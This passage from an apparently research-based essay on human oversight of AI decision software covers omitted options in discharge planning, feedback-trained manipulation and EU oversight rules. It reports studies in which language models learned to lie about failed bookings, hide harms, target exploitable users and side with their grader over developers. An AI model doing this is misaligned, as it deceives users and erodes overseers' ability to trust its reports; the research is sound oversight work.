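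Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products that learned from users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied that kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

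In one task, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The researchers then had another AI remove from the training data any conversations it judged harmful. The lying stopped, but the model steered users away from booking more than before. A user who decides against the trip has no reason to complain and may never know that the tool failed.

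In a second task, which is closer to policy B, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences. In a third task, Williams and colleagues had only 2% of the users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery didn't detect the change.

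These results show that such behaviour can arise even in a model that already had safety training, but not how often it would arise with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers and describe the smoking setup as unrealistic. Real users may also be harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models trained to win over simulated audiences, suggests that they could use what they know to penalise made-up claims.

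Evidence from a working product is more relevant to missing options. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in public use, found that people often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question and waited for a concrete answer. A model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these signals and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible answers. In discharge software, a bias against questions would be harmful, because a question such as "Who helps her with her pills?" may be the most useful thing the software could show.

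Sharma and colleagues found that users often liked conversations with the potential to disempower them. They also tested a reward model of the kind companies use to train assistants. It sometimes scored a disempowering answer above an available alternative, but the preference wasn't strong. Filtering users' reactions through a reward model may therefore remove some of the problem, though the researchers doubt that standard training of this kind is enough to reduce it reliably.

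### Siding with the grader

A model trained on approval might learn to do good work, or it might learn to do whatever its grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news stories and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and the users or the developer wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

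grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the grader opposes it

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the users or the developer has a negative gap. As a check, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to exploit its graders. Its gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

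The test was run on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities stayed close to neutral. In one honesty test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. What the documents had said about the grader affected whether the model kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

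This is stronger evidence than the 2024 experiments that a model can come to seek approval for its own sake, because the training run wasn't set up to produce that result. The study didn't test whether the model would try to change what the grader approves of, and the versions lacked the safety training that a released model would get. But if a doctor took the grader's place, a model like the late version would tend to propose what it expected her to approve, even when the hospital had asked for something else. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model could do well on safety tests simply because honesty earns a good grade there.

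### Whether approval is the right target

All of these methods try to give people what they want without illegitimately influencing what they want. Some researchers think that this aim needs to change. Mitelut and colleagues, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), argue that even a system that faithfully does what people intend can gradually leave them with less control over their lives, because its solutions increasingly affect which choices they have left. For example, a doctor's software might reduce readmissions for years, as she wanted, while the visiting nurses lose their jobs and nobody learns to plan a discharge any other way. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want developers to treat people's agency as a separate goal.

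The work mainly concerns future systems far more capable than people, and it offers a research programme more than a method. A developer would still need a way to measure agency. Counting the options open to someone would be a poor measure, since the Air Force's planning tools could offer 300 versions of the same airstrike.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in his post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation, and he doubts that a satisfactory definition exists. He suggests that people feel manipulated when they trace an action back to someone else's will instead of their own. But everyone's wishes have earlier causes, including upbringing, biology and conversations with other people, so the better a system can predict a person, the less the idea of an independent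 will makes sense. He thinks people mostly call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes considers and rejects several possible definitions. Penalising a system for any change in what people want would discourage it from telling them true facts. A system that had no goal for what people ended up believing would explain things badly, because a good teacher notices confusion and works to clear it up. In the comments, John Wentworth objects that a general intelligence probably solves problems by dividing them into parts, and that the parts must have some way to avoid overwriting each other's goals. If so, a natural idea of non-manipulation may exist even though nobody can yet state it. Byrnes replies that human thinking doesn't consist of such separate parts, and that people keep the wider goal in the back of their minds.

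Byrnes writes about a hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain and declines to comment on language models. Many cases are clear even though, as he convincingly argues, no sharp boundary separates helpful influence from manipulation. Telling someone that a failed booking succeeded is deception on any definition, and developers can train against it without settling the hard cases. His argument is stronger for a menu that shows only true and sensible plans, because a doctor could call the same selection helpful or manipulative depending on how she felt about the result.

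*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its role rather than with people's preferences, and that people's ratings are only evidence about those standards. On this view, someone who rates an assistant's answer is judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, not reporting a personal wish. For discharge software, the target would be good discharge planning, which might include asking how a patient manages at home even if most doctors skip the question. A shift in the doctors' tastes would then be a reason to distrust their ratings and would not change the target.

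This deals with policy B, but someone has to specify the standards. If the developer learns them from the ratings of doctors who have used the software for years, it is again relying on approval from people the software has influenced.

### Several judges and written rules

A developer doesn't have to rely on approval from one person whom the system has influenced. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. A panel of doctors who have never used the software would add further protection, because the software couldn't have shifted their preferences. Personalised systems lose much of this protection. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for them, warns that they could gradually shift people's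 preferences to suit a commercial or political purpose.

Written norms also help because a rule that every plan must address the patient's own wishes stays the same when a doctor's priorities drift. Byrnes worries that a capable system could slowly shift the norms as well. In a hospital, that could happen if the doctors who revise the rules use the software every day. Never revising the rules would avoid this, but it would lock in today's mistakes, just as relying on a doctor's original preferences would. A reasonable compromise is to keep the rules fixed while the software is learning and have people who don't use it review the rules against what happened to patients.

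## Ways to keep overlooked options in view

People who review a system's rules can repair an omission only if they know about it. Someone would have had to notice that the software couldn't propose a home visit before the woman with heart failure went home a fourth time. Designers can change each step so that it restores a lost option or at least records that it was dropped. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but mostly in short online experiments. Most of those tests were also aimed at stopping people from following bad advice, a slightly different problem from overlooking options.

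### Letting staff add what the schema lacks

The easiest fix is to add a text box with the question "What did you want to do that the system couldn't record?" For example, a doctor who arranges a home visit by phone might type "nurse to check pills at home". Once a month, a small group reads the entries, merges those that mean the same thing, and adds a code for any that recur. A language model could do the first round of sorting.

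There seems to be no direct test of this arrangement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, recommends a similar but weaker one called "system adaptability". Overseers might, for example, slow down the system's output or make the screen show more information. These changes help them see what the database contains but don't let them add to it.

Every new field adds work for whoever has to fill it in. If each ward invents its own code for a home visit, the hospital also loses the shared definitions that made the schema useful. Temporary codes would help, since staff could use them immediately and the monthly group could tidy them up later. Where AI agents work through the same schema, adding an action also gives them a new power, so the hospital should decide separately whether software may propose a home visit and whether it may order one.

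The log's main weakness is that it includes only options somebody thought of. A doctor who doesn't think of home visits will leave the box empty, as will a doctor in a hurry, so an empty log doesn't mean that nothing was overlooked.

### Writing a list before seeing the menu

Medicine and aviation have long used cognitive forcing functions, procedures that interrupt quick judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having doctors name an alternative hypothesis before they accept a diagnosis.

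*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested the idea with AI. In the experiment, 199 people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient that mattered. People could still see that ingredient in the photograph and choose it from the answer list, so these questions come close to testing what happens when an AI's list of options omits the best one.

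Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| Questions | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI missed the key ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI missed the key ingredient, about half of the people working without AI found it, but those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately hardly ever did. The forcing functions closed a little under half of that gap. They also cut the share of people who followed the AI's wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

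Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing functions must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

People found the forcing functions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by surveying staff might well choose the wrong design. Later work is broadly consistent with these findings. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *An Experimental Comparison* warns that interrupting people too much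 can make them perform worse or trust the system less.

These experiments asked for one answer, but a doctor planning a discharge needs several. The Oklahoma results suggest asking her for general approaches before asking for finished plans. The software might open with "What went wrong at home last time?" and show its menu only after she has typed something. If this took a minute per patient, a doctor with twelve patients would spend twelve minutes on it. This approach fails if she types "n/a" to get past the box, or if months of use have made her own ideas resemble the software's.

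Some overseers might welcome the extra work of writing part of the list of options themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to contribute something meaningful, and writing options would use their expertise better than checking someone else's.

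### Showing what the software removed

The discharge software could print a short note under its three plans:

- Rehabilitation unit: ten-day wait, limit is seven
- One more night in hospital: ranked fourth
- Conversation about the patient's goals: effect on readmission unknown

Each line would have a button to restore the plan, which the doctor could edit before approving. A doctor who knew the rehabilitation unit could then phone the unit to ask for an earlier place. The right to edit matters as much as the note, because an overseer who can only accept or refuse is in the weak position that Romer and Rosenthal described.

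The note should give the actual differences between plans as well as their ranks, so the doctor can tell whether a plan is barely worse than the best one or much worse.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes similar checks for hiring software. The checks cover whether the system offers a set of alternatives instead of a single prediction, whether overseers can adjust rankings, and how the company logs their changes. They are audit questions and don't show that these features improve decisions.

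Two findings support keeping the note short. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people who saw all of a language model's analysis of a case were not significantly more accurate, and the paper suggests the amount of text may have overwhelmed them. In the photo-labelling experiment, people did worse when they could choose options outside the shortlist. A doctor might therefore have to answer one question before restoring an option: "What do you know that isn't in the record?" A few words about a biscuit tin would be enough, and the hospital could add them to its log of information the schema can't hold.

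This remedy can't recover options that the software never produced, such as the home visit or stopping the painkiller. It might make things worse, because a list headed "Removed options" looks complete.

### Asking a second system or team

A hospital could get a second list of options from another company's software, or from a pharmacist and a visiting nurse. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use several AI advisers at once. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Participants made each prediction before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time.

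Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks, but the gains were small. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. The next table covers cases where people started with the right answer and most of the three AIs were wrong. It shows how often people kept their answer:

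| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people far more willing to stand by a correct answer, but less willing to switch when the majority was right. On the income task, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three AIs agreed and 46% of the time when one dissented. When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy.

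All of these questions had two possible answers, both on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether a second adviser brings up missing options. It does show a danger in displaying two lists side by side, which is that doctors may treat agreement between the systems as strong evidence when it is weak because both learned from similar discharge records. Showing only the plans that are on the second list but not the first would be safer.

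The second list also needs a different source of ideas. Language models from different companies often give similar answers, and if two systems both aim to reduce thirty-day readmissions, that shared goal can lead both to leave out a conversation about the patient's wishes. A visiting nurse costs more than a second software licence, but she has seen patients' homes and may suggest options that both systems miss.

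### Hiding the menu in random cases

None of these remedies measures how much a hospital's menu affects what doctors choose. The hospital could measure this by hiding the menu in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results, as the Dane County trial did with a risk score.

In the laboratory study *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with or without an AI's suggestions. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without its suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes. Tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66% of those questions, compared with about 76% for online participants, so expertise helped only modestly.

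A hospital could run a milder version in which nobody loses the software's help. In one in ten cases, for example, the software would prepare its menu but hide it until the doctor had saved a draft plan. The hospital could then compare the draft, the menu and the final choice for each of these patients to see how the menu changes doctors' plans. To learn whether the menu helps patients, the hospital would have to withhold it completely in some cases.

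Measuring the menu's effect on health also takes far more patients than measuring its effect on choices. Suppose doctors order home visits for 5% of patients without the menu and 1% with it. By the standard formula, a study with about 280 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the menu cut readmissions from 20% to 18%, an equal chance of detecting that drop would require about 6,000 patients in each group. One hospital could probably measure the effect on choices within months, but might have to join with others to measure the effect on health.

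The comparison will underestimate the software's influence if long use has already changed what doctors draft on their own, so including some doctors who have never used it would help. Hospitals should also leave warnings about dangerous drug combinations switched on throughout, because the harm from missing one is immediate and well understood.

### Three numbers to track

Most existing measures compare a person's decision with the advice shown on the screen. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, counts how often people follow or override the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement with an AI isn't enough to show that people rely on it appropriately. Wilson and colleagues want surveys of how often practitioners override AI in real workplaces. These methods help researchers study automation bias, but none would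 reveal that the AI had left out an option, such as a home visit.

The measures below are proposals, not established practice, though researchers have used some of their parts:

| Measure | Calculation | Harmless reason for a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Off-menu gap | Share of plans that aren't on the menu when doctors draft without seeing it, minus the share when they see it first | The menu's plans are better than the ones doctors give up |
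| Variety | 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each approach) | Doctors have learned which approach works best |
| Omission rate | Share of sampled cases in which experts working blind name a good plan that the menu lacks | The experts chose unusually difficult cases |

Like an approval rate, the rate at which doctors choose options outside the AI's menu means little by itself. But if they choose such options in 2% of cases when they see the menu before deciding and in 15% when it is hidden, the 13-point gap shows that the menu is changing many decisions.

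A hospital can measure the variety in doctors' plans by squaring each approach's share of the plans, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Suppose 40% of plans are drug changes, 30% clinic visits, 20% home visits and 10% longer stays. The squares add up to 0.30, so the score is 3.3, about what it would be if doctors were choosing evenly among three approaches. If the shares a year later are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the score is 1.9. The hospital should group plans by general approach first, or fifty different drug doses would look like a wide choice. It should also compare the trend with wards that don't use the software, since the patients may have changed.

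The omission rate is the most direct of the three and the most expensive. Experts who don't use the software would each read a sample of cases and list plans without seeing the menu. Other experts would then rate all the plans without knowing where each came from, and the hospital would count only omitted plans that scored at least as well as the menu's best. The Oklahoma researchers pooled and rated parking ideas similarly. The number of experts listing plans has to stay the same from year to year, because a larger panel will nearly always find more omitted plans.

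### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight to be effective, doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

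Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum reproduce in full in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), says that overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that this requires a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present.

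Article 14 doesn't mention who drafts the options. The doctor in the hospital example could have all five abilities and still never see a home visit listed as an option. A regulator might address the problem indirectly, since the lack of a code for home visits is a limitation that overseers should understand, and the article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues offer some support for this reading. They say effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the right intentions, and that enough knowledge includes knowing an action that would reduce the risk. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require companies to look for actions their software leaves out.

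The technical standards could fill this gap, but the draft on human oversight doesn't obviously do so. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of the European draft. Its contents list has headings for testing automation bias and for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. No heading is about missing options, though the part on identifying risk scenarios could cover them. The public comment period closed on 7 October 2026.

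Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether a company complies. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button". This is cheap, but the auditor may approve oversight that doesn't work. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers monitor a system for a while and record whether they catch its errors. This gives real evidence, but it is expensive and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

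Experiments could measure how often overseers notice that an option is missing. Testers could take cases where experts agree on the best action, remove that action from the AI's list of options, and count how often overseers name it anyway. A company could run this test before selling the software, and a hospital could repeat it each year.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between people who check individual outputs in real time, people who study the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. Noticing missing options is mostly a job for the people who study the system over time, because a single discharge without a home visit looks normal and the pattern might only stand out after five hundred in a row.

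### Promises about military AI

Official promises about military AI mostly concern who makes the final decision. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

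Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement therefore has no published text that could specify who drafts the options.

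An earlier agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, made in Lima in 2024, was narrower and clearer. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that they agreed humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is worth having because it rules out a launch that no person chose, but a president could keep it while choosing from a software-written list of strikes that left out the option to wait. The strike on the school at Minab would probably have met the Shenzhen standard too, because somebody presumably approved it.

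### When a short menu is better

One objection to these methods is that they take time and may make decisions worse, and the evidence partly supports it. Players of the wildfire game did best with a very short list, the forcing functions in the meal experiment brought no overall gain, and doctors who must read more about each patient will see fewer patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that having a person approve every case is the strongest but slowest form of control, and that it becomes rubber-stamping when the workload is high. It recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes.

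Speed should take priority when a delay would do more harm than a missing option. The people overseeing the drone had seven seconds, so a longer menu would have been useless to them. A short menu also makes sense when designers know all the options and get quick, reliable feedback on the results, or when a mistake is easy to reverse, as when a bank briefly blocks a suspicious card payment.

A hospital emergency team can spend an afternoon beforehand working out which options its software leaves out, then use a short menu during an emergency. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that overseers of AI agents need to act in advance as well as react. It also raises the question of whether the company that builds the system or the organisation that uses it should be responsible for this. For missing options, both probably have to be, since the builder controls the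 schema and the hospital knows its patients.

For slower decisions, the hospital can reserve a wider search for the patients it is most likely to help. Suppose the search takes a doctor four minutes per patient and finds a better plan for two patients in every hundred. Finding each better plan then takes 200 minutes. If ten of the hundred patients keep coming back, and one of the two who would benefit is among them, searching only for those ten takes 40 minutes per better plan. The woman with heart failure would have qualified, because her repeated returns were already evidence that the usual plans weren't working.

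A backlog of decisions alone doesn't justify showing reviewers fewer options, because the organisation often controls the size of the backlog. At Minab, the hurry came from the pace of the campaign rather than from the target, and commanders could have postponed the older entries until later in the week, after someone had checked them.
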